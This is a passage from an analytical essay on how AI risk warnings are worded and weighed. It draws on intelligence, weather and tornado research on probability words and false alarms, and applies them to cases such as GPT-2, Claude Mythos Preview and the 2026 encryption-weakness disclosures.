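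Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively against multiplying a guessed probability of extinction by the value of the future and presenting the product to a government. Their argument gives less support to using words instead, because if somebody's 10 percent is a guess, their "serious possibility" is the same guess in a form that is harder to challenge. Numbers are well worth asking for when a forecast has a deadline and a clear outcome, such as "There is a 30 percent chance that our next model will pass the threshold in this test by June." A lab that makes many such forecasts will soon have a record that outsiders can check. A figure for catastrophe this century is better treated as one person's opinion, with the name and the reasons attached.

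A forecaster can give a number and also say how imprecise it is. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of models from human feedback, published several estimates, including a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover. He told readers not to take the digits too seriously, because he might answer the same kind of question with 33 percent one day and 66 percent another. Readers could then tell how rough the estimate was, which they could not have learned from "high" or "serious".

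### Reading the AI warnings of 2025 and 2026

AI warnings from the past two years include most of the habits Kent complained about. The table shows how a hurried but intelligent reader might interpret five of them, and what that reader would still have to ask.

| Warning | Possible readings | What is missing from the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025: it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards | The model is probably dangerous; there is a remote chance that it is; the tests can't tell | A probability, or a plain statement that nobody can give one; how often the tests would catch the capability |
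| The Five Eyes intelligence partners, June 2026: "not years, it is months" | Two months; twenty months; soon, as a figure of speech | How likely this is; a latest date; the event that would show the time had come |
| OpenAI, November 2026: AI could conceivably bring a rush of advances in pretraining as early as 2027 | A remote speculation; something the company half expects | Any odds; how large an advance would count |
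| Paul Christiano, November 2026: "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" | More likely than not; perhaps 10 percent, which is high for such a harm | A number or range; what counts as a takeover |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026: a 35 to 65% chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | An even chance; a range between forecasters who disagree; one shared but vague estimate | What the two ends stand for; how good the evidence is; what "virtually all" leaves out |

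"Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence, but people can easily mistake it for a description of the model. In the last section's invented example, one negative test left a 9.5 percent chance that the model had the dangerous capability. A lab could truthfully write that it had not ruled the capability out at that probability, or at 0.5 or 60 percent. Under Kent's rule, the phrase is equivalent to an unqualified "possible", and it is proper if the lab can't estimate the odds. Anthropic usefully added that it could no longer rule the danger out in the way it had for earlier models, so readers could at least tell that the case for safety had become weaker.

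However, "cannot rule out" becomes less informative the more often it is used. If labs write it about every new model, an official will not be able to tell a model that barely raised the concern from one that nearly confirmed it. Anthropic's earlier statement that there was a "substantial probability" its next model would need the safeguards comes closer to stating a likelihood, but it has the same fault as "serious possibility". A board of executives could agree on the wording while privately thinking of anything from 20 to 80 percent.

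"Not years, it is months" conveys urgency and is easy to remember, which helps when the readers are busy ministers. But it makes a flat assertion instead of giving a probability, so readers can't tell whether the five governments were nearly certain or thought it more likely than not. Nor can they tell whether "months" means three or twenty, which determines what measures are feasible. A hospital can change its passwords in three months but probably can't replace its computer systems. Official phrases can also suggest conflicting levels of urgency, as when American officials urged a faster change of encryption in December 2026 while seeing no "immediate and widespread threat".

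OpenAI's remark concerned pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. "Could" and "conceivable" both appear in Kent's list of synonyms for "possible", and he wanted writers not to combine them, because the second hedge adds no information. Taken literally, a second hedge can also lower the stated probability. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 percent, "we believe it likely" would mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent, which no writer intends. The bare "possible" is for cases in which nobody can estimate the odds. OpenAI has the records of its own training runs and staff who are trying to make such advances, so it is better placed than almost anyone to say whether it meant 5 percent or 40.

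Christiano's "high risk" is also ambiguous because "risk" mixes the chance of a harm with its severity. A doctor might call a 5 percent chance of dying in an operation high and a 5 percent chance of a sore throat low. Listeners can't work out the number from his 2023 estimate either, because that covered a takeover at any time and he was now talking about three years. If he meant 15 percent, some of the audience in Toronto will have thought he expects a takeover, and others that he was using a strong word for a small chance.

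The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, came closest to what Kent wanted, with numbers, a date and an outcome. But its range of 35 to 65 percent covers three bands of the American scale, from "unlikely" to "likely". Ranges are also generally ambiguous. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin point out that if analysts gave only numbers, a range could unambiguously express the analyst's own uncertainty. In "likely (55–80%)", the range only defines the word. In a group forecast, it may instead show how far apart the most and least worried members are. A decision-maker would want to know whether the range reflects individual uncertainty or disagreement, because two people firmly at 35 and 65 percent have something to argue about, while two people who are both unsure may just need more data.

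By January 2028 anyone will be able to check the outcome, though some people will dispute what counts as "virtually all". The outcome won't help much in judging the forecasters, because a prediction of 50 percent earns a Brier score of 0.25 either way. The group's reputation will have to depend on its other dated predictions, particularly those well above or below 50 percent.

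## How sure should one be before warning, and what do false alarms cost?

Executives who are told there is a 9.5 percent chance of a dangerous capability still have to decide whether that is high enough to delay a release. That depends on what the delay would cost and how much harm it would prevent. Weather services face the same choice every winter, and much of the research on this choice is about them.

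### The action threshold

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, asked students to play the manager of a company that salts roads. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and the penalty was $5,000 if a student didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing. When the chance of freezing is 30 percent, leaving the roads unsalted costs $1,500 on average, so salting is cheaper. When the chance is 10 percent, it costs $500, so the manager should take the risk. The two choices cost the same at 20 percent, which is $1,000 divided by $5,000. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, give the general rule that one should pay for a precaution when the probability of the loss exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the size of the loss.

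Salt prevents the whole loss in this game, but most precautions prevent only part of a loss. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a share e of a loss L. If the probability of the danger is p, the precaution saves p × e × L on average. It is worth taking when this saving is greater than C, which happens when p is above the action threshold, C ÷ (e × L).

In the invented example of the biology test, suppose delaying the model costs the lab $200 million. If the model has the capability and the lab releases it without the delay, the expected loss is $10 billion, after allowing for the chance that nobody carries out an attack. The safeguards the lab could build during the delay would prevent half of that loss, or $5 billion. The threshold is therefore $200 million ÷ $5 billion, or 4 percent.

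At 9.5 percent, the estimate after one negative test, the delay saves $475 million on average, which is well worth its cost. After three independent negative tests, the estimate falls to 1.8 percent, so the delay would save only $90 million on average and the lab should release the model. But if the three tests shared a flaw, the estimate would still be 9.5 percent and releasing the model would be a mistake. The decision depends on whether the tests were independent, and executives may not think to ask about that.

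Using a threshold doesn't require a precise probability. Two experts who put the chance at 6 and 30 percent can agree on the delay without agreeing on the probability, because both estimates are above the threshold. If their estimates were 2 and 6 percent, the threshold would fall between them, so they would disagree about the delay, and it would be worth finding out why their estimates differ.

The other inputs are as uncertain as the probability, and they can move the threshold a long way. It rises to 40 percent if the safeguards would prevent only 5 percent of the loss, or if they work as hoped but the lab counts only a tenth of the loss because it expects the rest to fall on people who can't sue it. The rule also treats a certain loss of $200 million as equivalent to a 4 percent chance of losing $5 billion. Many people would pay extra to avoid the disaster, especially one that kills people,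 and for them the threshold is lower.

### Telling someone requires less certainty

Suppose the experts' estimate is 2 percent. That is too low to justify the delay, but an executive who hears it can do other things, such as paying an outside team $5 million for a better test. Say this test finds the capability 80 percent of the time when it is present and gives a false positive 5 percent of the time when it is absent. A correct positive leads to a $200 million delay that prevents $5 billion of losses, a net gain of $4.8 billion. A false positive leads to the same delay and wastes the $200 million.

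At a probability of 2 percent, the correct positives are worth about $77 million on average. After subtracting about $10 million for false positives and $5 million for the test, the gain is about $62 million. The test is worth its cost at any probability above roughly 0.4 percent, a tenth of the threshold for the delay. An evaluator who tells no one until the estimate reaches 4 percent misses the chance to benefit from the test at lower probabilities.

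Some dangers are too unlikely to warn about, because decision-makers have limited attention. An executive who received a message about every one-in-a-million danger would soon stop reading the messages.

Evaluators who keep quiet about a 3 percent chance because they know the executives would never delay a release for it are making the executives' decision for them. They also know less than the executives about how disruptive a delay would be. For example, they may not know that the release date has already slipped for another reason, so a delay would make little difference. The same warning may also go to people who would act on a lower probability. A health ministry that can easily check its stocks of protective equipment may want to hear about a danger that would not justify stopping a product.

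Weather researchers have suggested that forecasters could keep the public's trust by warning only at higher probabilities. LeClerc objected that this imposes somebody else's tolerance for risk on the people who have to decide, and may mislead them. It also makes silence misleading, because executives who don't know that evaluators are holding back anything below 4 percent will think there is nothing to worry about. Evaluators can reasonably ask executives what their threshold is and report that an estimate falls below it, but applying the threshold without telling them does harm.

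### Why fewer misses mean more false alarms

A computer program advised the students when to salt. LeClerc set it to give that advice at different probabilities of frost for different groups. The table shows the results over the game's 60 nights, on 18 of which the temperature fell to freezing. The last column is the total cost for a manager who always followed the advice.

| Program advises salting at | Warnings | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
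|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% or more | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% or more | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% or more | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 |

All four groups had the same forecasts, so raising the threshold could only reduce false alarms by causing more misses. This trade-off is the central result of signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed after the Second World War to study radar operators and other observers. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires better evidence. An inquiry may recommend that an agency warn sooner after a miss, and another may recommend more caution after a false alarm, but if the evidence stays the same, these recommendations only lower the threshold and raise it again.

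Chan (1979), in *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, argued that assessing warnings requires considering the policies they serve as well as their accuracy. The salting game supports this. The program's warnings were most accurate when it warned only if the chance was at least 40 percent, with 7 of 15 coming true, but that rule cost the most. Under the cheapest rule, 29 of 45 warnings were false alarms.

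When the threshold for warning is low, most justified warnings will turn out to be false alarms. If a lab delayed 21 models that each had a 9.5 percent chance of being dangerous, about 19 of the delays would prove unnecessary. Each delay would still have been the right decision given what the lab knew. Executives should hear this before the first delay, because it will sound like an excuse if they first hear it after many false alarms.

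### When the possible loss is enormous

One objection is that this rule justifies acting on almost any alarm if the possible loss is large enough. Suppose someone values the loss from human extinction at $10,000 trillion and thinks a delay costing $200 million would prevent half of it. The rule then favors delay if the probability of the danger is above one in 25 million. Nobody can distinguish a probability that small from one a thousand times smaller, so in practice the rule would approve every proposed delay.

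George W. Bush's administration came close to adopting such a rule. In late 2001 American officials were investigating contacts between Pakistani nuclear scientists and Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a one percent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind called this the "one percent doctrine" and made the phrase the title of his 2006 book.

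Cheney was right that a one percent chance of a nuclear attack deserves a serious response. If an attack would cost $1 trillion and a response would halve that loss, it is worth spending up to $5 billion at a probability of one percent, which would fund extensive investigation. But Cheney's doctrine treats the one percent as a certainty, which would justify spending up to $500 billion, a hundred times too much. It ignores the probability, which officials need to choose the size of the response. Suskind saw the same thinking behind the invasion of Iraq, and the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence article includes the hundreds of thousands of deaths in that war among the possible costs of a false alarm.

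One reply to the objection is that precautions can also cause catastrophes. Suppose a pause at one lab lowers that lab's chance of causing a disaster by 0.5 percentage points, but lets a less careful competitor take the lead and raises the competitor's chance of causing the same disaster by 0.6 points. The pause then makes the disaster more likely, and the size of the disaster doesn't affect the comparison because it is the same in both cases. People who disagree about pausing AI often disagree about how much a pause would raise the risk from competitors, and a larger estimate of the loss will not settle that.

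Decision-makers can also begin with cheap measures and require better evidence for expensive ones. The next table extends the invented example by assuming an expected loss of $10 billion if the capability exists.

| Measure | Cost | Loss prevented | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the measure above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor users and block dangerous requests | $5 million | $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
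| Delay the release and build safeguards | $200 million | $5 billion | 4% | 4.9% |
| Cancel the model | $3 billion | $9 billion | 33% | 70% |

The last column matters most. Cancelling the model looks worthwhile at 33 percent if the only alternative is to do nothing. But cancelling costs $2.8 billion more than delaying and prevents another $4 billion of losses, so it is the better choice only above 70 percent. At 9.5 percent, the lab should delay the model rather than cancel it. In the earlier example, a single positive test would have raised the estimate to 75 percent, enough to justify cancelling.

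A lab can also drop a reversible measure if later tests are reassuring. It can end a delay at any time, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and a government can't undo a war. However, the burden of reversible measures can grow. Twelve successive one-month delays set a lab back about as much as a one-year delay, though each will look small when the executives approve it. Where no modest measure would help, the only choices may be to accept the danger or to make a very large sacrifice to avoid it.

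### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

Besides wasting a precaution, a false alarm may make people less likely to respond to the next warning, as in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) tested whether a false alarm would weaken people's fear and their efforts to protect themselves the next time. He warned people in a laboratory that they were about to receive an electric shock. In some experiments, three warnings led up to the shock over three minutes. People could protect themselves at any point, and Breznitz noticed that most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. He found that false alarms did reduce fear, and he went on to test whether explaining their causes could restore credibility.

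A later experiment measured how people respond when they know that many alarms are false. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, gave 138 students a task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were real. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were real. Responding to warnings of rare catastrophes this way would be dangerous. If one warning in ten is real and people act on one in ten, chosen more or less at random, they will ignore nine-tenths of the real dangers.

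Tornadoes offer evidence from outside the laboratory. According to *Cry Wolf Effect?*, about 75 percent of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the share varies by area. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter studied tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after allowing for other differences. When the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher.

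Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and the length of advance notice had effects of about the same size. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms. Their results are strong evidence that false alarms can lead to deaths, although areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the researchers could not measure.

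Not everyone ignores warnings after a false alarm. LeClerc cites research on hurricanes in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily said they would do so again. His own experiment, which he later published with his supervisor as *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), helps explain when false alarms do damage. He analysed results from 354 of the 388 students who took part. Some saw only the temperature forecast and the program's advice, while others also saw the probability of frost.

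Students trusted the program less when it gave more false alarms, but the effect was small. On a scale from 1 to 6, average trust was 2.3 in the group with the most false alarms and 2.8 in the group with the fewest. Raising the program's threshold from 20 to 30 percent did not significantly change trust, the quality of decisions or how often students followed the advice. Showing the probability had a much larger effect. Among students whose program used the 20 percent threshold, it cut the expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991 (the best possible was $920), and they followed the advice more often.

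Bolton and Katok found a similar result with a different game. In each of 100 rounds, players could pay 25 or 75 tokens, depending on their group, to avoid the risk of losing 100. Some saw the probability of the loss, some saw a recommendation and some saw both. Recommendations worked slightly better when the right choice was what players would have done anyway. When the right choice went against their habit, players who saw a probability made it 88 percent of the time in one version and 94 percent in the other, compared with 62 and 68 percent for those who saw only a recommendation. False alarms also did more damage when players saw only a recommendation. Explaining how the experimenters had calculated the recommendation did not make up for leaving out the probability.

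Following a warning usually means departing from habit, so these results support stating the probability along with the advice. People who are told only to "delay the model" will feel misled if it turns out to be harmless. They will have less reason to feel misled if they were also told that there was a 10 percent chance it was dangerous, and that this was enough to justify a delay.

### Dangers that come only once

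These experiments only partly resemble AI warnings. The students made dozens of decisions, saw accurate probabilities, and found out each time whether they had been right. A minister may hear one serious warning about AI and biological weapons in a whole career, with a probability that is partly a guess, and never learn whether it was correct. Without that feedback, officials can't learn how reliable a source is, and they may judge every later warning by a single famous mistake, as French and German officials did in 2022 when they remembered Iraq.

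Volcanoes are a closer comparison, because few officials deal with more than one major eruption. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that people lose faith in alerts most when they treat them as yes-or-no predictions and the predictions keep failing. But false alarms don't always bring blame. The paper notes that the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière in Guadeloupe was later viewed with approval even though the feared eruption did not follow, while failures to warn at other volcanoes drew lasting criticism.

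*False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note on hazard warnings, advises officials to include uncertainty routinely, say what they do not know about a threat, and explain afterwards why a false alarm occurred. This advice applies well to AI, but the measured effects of false alarms, such as the tornado figures, are not a sound basis for predicting how a cabinet will respond to a second warning about a chatbot.

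The people who act on warnings also face uneven blame. In The Cipher Brief, the former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst argues that a policymaker who acts on a mistaken warning suffers visible personal consequences, whereas the blame for ignoring a correct one spreads across the institution. Weather forecasters have the opposite incentive. LeClerc notes that they tend to warn too often because a missed storm looks worse than a false alarm. An AI executive who delays a product is more like the policymaker, since the lost revenue appears in the next quarter's accounts. The former analyst wants senior leaders to defend subordinates who acted sensibly on good intelligence, even if the feared event does not happen. That means judging them by the estimate they had and the threshold they applied.

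### The warning that prevents its own event

According to the King's Centre article, when people mistake a successful warning for a false alarm, the damage to the warner's reputation may make intelligence services more cautious and leaders less responsive the next time.

LeClerc's students could see the night's temperature whether or not they had salted the roads, so they always knew whether the precaution had been necessary. But when a lab adds safeguards and no attack follows, the model may never have had the capability, the safeguards may have stopped an attacker, or nobody may have tried. The absence of an attack is consistent with all three, so it does little to show which is true.

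Other evidence is more useful for judging whether the warning was right. The lab can retest the model later with better methods to find out whether it had the capability. Its records may contain attempts by users to get past the safeguards. The most useful evidence may come from another developer releasing a comparable model without the precaution. If no harm follows then either, the danger was probably smaller than the warning suggested, provided that the two models are comparable and that someone would notice the misuse.

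### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. It published only a small version at first, because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Many researchers accused the company of seeking publicity and complained that they could not check its results. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

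OpenAI described the GPT-2 release as an experiment and said it was not sure it was making the right decision. People often cite the episode as a false alarm, and GPT-2 does look harmless beside later models. However, the precaution had only minor drawbacks and was easy to reverse. It delayed a research model by nine months, while outsiders could study the smaller versions. Even a modest chance of serious misuse would have justified the delay if waiting prevented much of the harm.

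That condition was the weak point, because in August 2019 two graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. From then on, OpenAI's restraint could prevent very little. The copy was available without restrictions, and no obvious wave of abuse followed. This suggests that the immediate danger was small, but it doesn't show that there was none, because people who post machine-written text rarely say so. The staged release was defensible as a precaution, but OpenAI gave no probability of harm, so neither its supporters nor its critics could say afterwards how wrong it had been.

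### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was a leap in the ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access to the model, with up to $100 million in free use, so that they could repair their systems first.

Anthropic was quickly accused of hyping its Mythos model. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model and suspected the company of "planting seeds in the hype garden". Some people thought the podcast host Rob Wiblin's explanatory video about the model was alarmist, and he replied in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question. Anthropic had a commercial interest in seeming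 to own a uniquely powerful model, but nobody could tell from that whether the claim was true.

Outside testers could evaluate the model. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that AI cyber capabilities were already improving rapidly and that the model was a step up from its predecessors, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* brought together the public evidence and considered Anthropic's two claims separately.

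The evidence supported Anthropic on exploiting known weaknesses. Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of cyber tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence was less clear on finding weaknesses. The number of serious flaws on public record across 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

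Sceptics had also compared Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched it on several tests and had launched without leading to a catastrophe. Such a comparison can expose a false alarm, but Epoch AI found that the two models were less alike than they seemed. Some of the tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners, and others were so easy that both models scored close to the maximum. On the combined index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Its safe launch is therefore only weak evidence against the worst fears about Mythos Preview.

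Anthropic's warning about the model's abilities was partly confirmed and partly unproven, so it was more accurate than the word "hype" implies. The case for restricting access also did not depend on certainty, because a temporary limit costs a company revenue but gives defenders time to make repairs that remain useful even if the danger was overstated. Tests of ability can't show whether a general release in April would have set off a wave of attacks. What attackers do with freely downloadable models of similar skill would be better evidence, because no company can restrict those.

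## Why should anyone believe a warning whose evidence is withheld?

Outside testers could check much of what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview because they could run the model. On 2 December 2026, the US government issued a warning that the public could not check. Officials said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, but they did not name the encryption or describe the discoveries.

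People who can't examine the evidence have to judge the warner instead. They can ask how often the warner has been right, what the warner gains from being believed, and whether anyone with different interests has seen the evidence. AI labs have given formal warnings for only a few years, so their record is little help in judging their reliability, and people mostly argue about their motives.

### What a lab gains from alarm and from reassurance

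A lab that calls its model dangerous is also calling it powerful, which may impress customers and investors. Critics accused OpenAI of hyping GPT-2 in this way, and Anthropic of doing the same with Mythos Preview. A warning may also lead to rules that a rich company can afford to follow and a small rival can't, and a general slowdown suits whoever is ahead. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The possible advantage to Anthropic doesn't show that he was insincere, since a slowdown would also cost it sales. Labs also sometimes oppose the rules that their warnings invite, as OpenAI did with SB 1047, the California safety bill.

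People also suspect labs of playing dangers down. Labs make money by releasing models, and a finding of danger can delay a release, frighten customers and attract regulators. Staff who interpret an ambiguous test therefore have a reason to find it reassuring. Outsiders mostly see the results the lab chooses to publish.

A lab's warning should count for less, and its silence for more, if we suspect it of seeking publicity than if we suspect it of avoiding bad news. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. A lab that enjoys publicity would warn about 90 percent of dangerous models and 45 percent of harmless ones, so its warning has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the chance of danger to 33 percent. A lab that dreads bad news would warn about only 40 percent of dangerous models and 4 percent of harmless ones, so its warning has a ratio of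 10 and raises the chance to 71 percent. Silence from the publicity-seeking lab lowers the chance to about 4 percent, while silence from the reluctant lab lowers it only to about 14 percent.

Someone who thinks labs exaggerate danger should discount their warnings but take some comfort from their silence, while someone who thinks labs conceal danger should take their warnings seriously but find little comfort in their silence. Dismissing every warning as hype and every reassurance as a cover-up makes sense only if a lab's statements are unrelated to what it finds.

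Admissions that embarrass the lab deserve more weight. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, and revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk. Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to invent such a lapse.

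### The encryption warnings of late 2026

Most secure internet connections depend on one of two kinds of mathematics, RSA or elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could break both, though nobody has built one. The American standards agency, NIST, has therefore published "post-quantum" replacements. Several use lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

People were already nervous by late November. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes rumours that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. On 30 November, Anthropic published papers reporting that an unreleased model had found a new quantum attack on some lattice systems.

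Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with outside cryptographers, who published their own verdict on the same day. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack was nowhere near practical. It would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations on a quantum computer, a number with over 300 digits, to break even the smallest versions of the NIST standards. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are still impractical.

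The attack mattered to theorists because it meant that scaling up the standards in a certain way would increase their security against quantum computers much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The group expected researchers to improve the attack soon but did not know whether the improvements would ever threaten real systems. It advised everyone to keep switching to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources.

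Anthropic had also said that the results had no practical consequences for today's security. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that there was still a backlash, with experts objecting that quantum computers were years away from use outside research laboratories. The critics could make that objection because they could see exactly what Anthropic had found.

Two days later the government issued two notices about the undisclosed discoveries. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office jointly said that the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". In the other, the NSA alone referred to "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*) and told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed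 up their switch immediately.

The two notices are compatible, although Reuters could not immediately reconcile them, because a threat can be significant without being immediate. The NSA also used "significant threat" to describe the discoveries together with the older worry about quantum computers. It was addressing people whose secrets may have to last for decades, and adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Some of the urgency had nothing to do with AI, because the NSA's existing rules set a deadline of 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

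Few readers will read two official notices this carefully, and the experiments on probability words suggest that many would have misread even one. The phrase "immediate and widespread" is especially unclear, because it rules out only a threat that is both. A threat could still be immediate for a few systems, or widespread in two years.

Others also called for urgent action but added no evidence. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged organisations to switch as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been briefed, that the matter was "a big deal" and that it could not give all the details yet. He told readers to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*,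 reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to move quickly.

Investors had to guess whether the claims were true. Shares in cybersecurity companies soared and cryptocurrencies plunged. By Saturday 5 December, bitcoin was trading more than 25 percent below Tuesday's close, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Bitcoin's signatures depend on elliptic curves, so the sellers may have been right, though they may also have been panicking.

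That Saturday, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to calm things down with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, had no connection with the lattice papers and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. A US official told Axios that people did not need to hoard food. Bitcoin rose about 3 percent within three minutes of the statement and lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

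| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| What the public can see | The algorithm and the mathematical argument for it | A statement that weaknesses exist |
| Systems affected | Certain structured lattices | Some current cryptography, which nobody has officially named |
| Distance from a practical attack | Far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations for the smallest standards | "No immediate threat", with no figure |
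| Who can look for mistakes | Any competent mathematician | The two labs and those they or the government have told |

### How much the endorsements and the labs' own plans add

By the end of the week the warning had the support of two labs, several other companies, and American, British and Australian agencies. Most of this support probably goes back to the same few disclosures, so it is weaker confirmation than the number of supporters suggests. The two labs' separate discoveries are stronger evidence, as is the British agency's judgement, although its information came from the NSA. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes the British agency's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the discovery was new and valid. Cryptographers can usually settle whether a mathematical attack works, so a competent agency's word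 on that deserves more trust than its opinion about when AI will become dangerous.

Some cryptographers have reason to be wary of the NSA. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened the suspicion that the agency had planted a weakness in a random-number generator that NIST had standardised. But this time the NSA was recommending standards that researchers from many countries had publicly tried to break for years, and the outside cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's papers gave the same advice.

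The best public support for the labs' statement is their plan for their own systems. Both companies moved up their switch to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. By comparison, an executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 to protect their most important systems with post-quantum key exchange, until 2031 for digital signatures and until 2035 to finish. Replacing encryption in a hurry takes engineers away from other work and can break things, and a lab that only wanted attention could have issued the statement without committing to it.

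Switching encryption costs the labs less than it seems to, because they would have had to switch eventually and are paying only to do it sooner. They also have their own reason to switch, since they have valuable models to protect. As of December 2026 they had only promised to do it, but outsiders can check part of the change, because anyone who connects to a company's website can see what encryption it offers. The mid-2027 date also suggests that the labs think the weaknesses are serious enough to hurry but don't expect criminals to exploit them within weeks.

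Secrecy also did less damage here than it might have, because the recommended precaution was worth taking anyway. An operator who thinks the labs are exaggerating still has to prepare for quantum computers. The withheld evidence affects only how fast to move, and knowing which systems are vulnerable would help a great deal with that decision. Naming those systems would also show attackers where to look. But a determined attacker already has a good idea of where to look from Prince's advice about RSA and elliptic curves, while a cautious hospital manager who reads only official notices doesn't know which systems are at risk.

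The outside cryptographers had asked the labs to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack, and how much effort they spent on each. The labs could share some of this without revealing the weaknesses. People deciding where to move their data would learn more from a report that a thousand agents had spent a month attacking one of the post-quantum standards without success than from the bare assurance that the standards are unaffected.

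### Secret intelligence made public before the invasion of Ukraine

Governments had recently tried to make secret evidence persuasive in another field. From late 2021 the United States and Britain published unusually specific intelligence about Russia's plans for Ukraine. In December *The Washington Post* reported an American assessment that Russia was preparing an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January the British Foreign Office named a former Ukrainian member of parliament whom it said Moscow was considering as leader of a pro-Russian government. In February the US State Department said that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack, using corpses and actors, as a pretext for war.

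Matt Lee, an Associated Press reporter, asked the department's spokesman, Ned Price, for evidence of the film. Price replied that the declassified information was the evidence. Lee objected that it was only an allegation and brought up Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

Poland and the Baltic states, with their long experience of Moscow, needed little convincing. France and Germany were doubtful both because they remembered Iraq and because they reasoned differently about Russia. After the invasion, General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* that the Americans had been right, and that the French services had thought conquering Ukraine would be so damaging to Russia that it would choose another option. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine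 had complained in January that the warnings were spreading panic and damaging the economy, though he also had reasons to stay calm in public.

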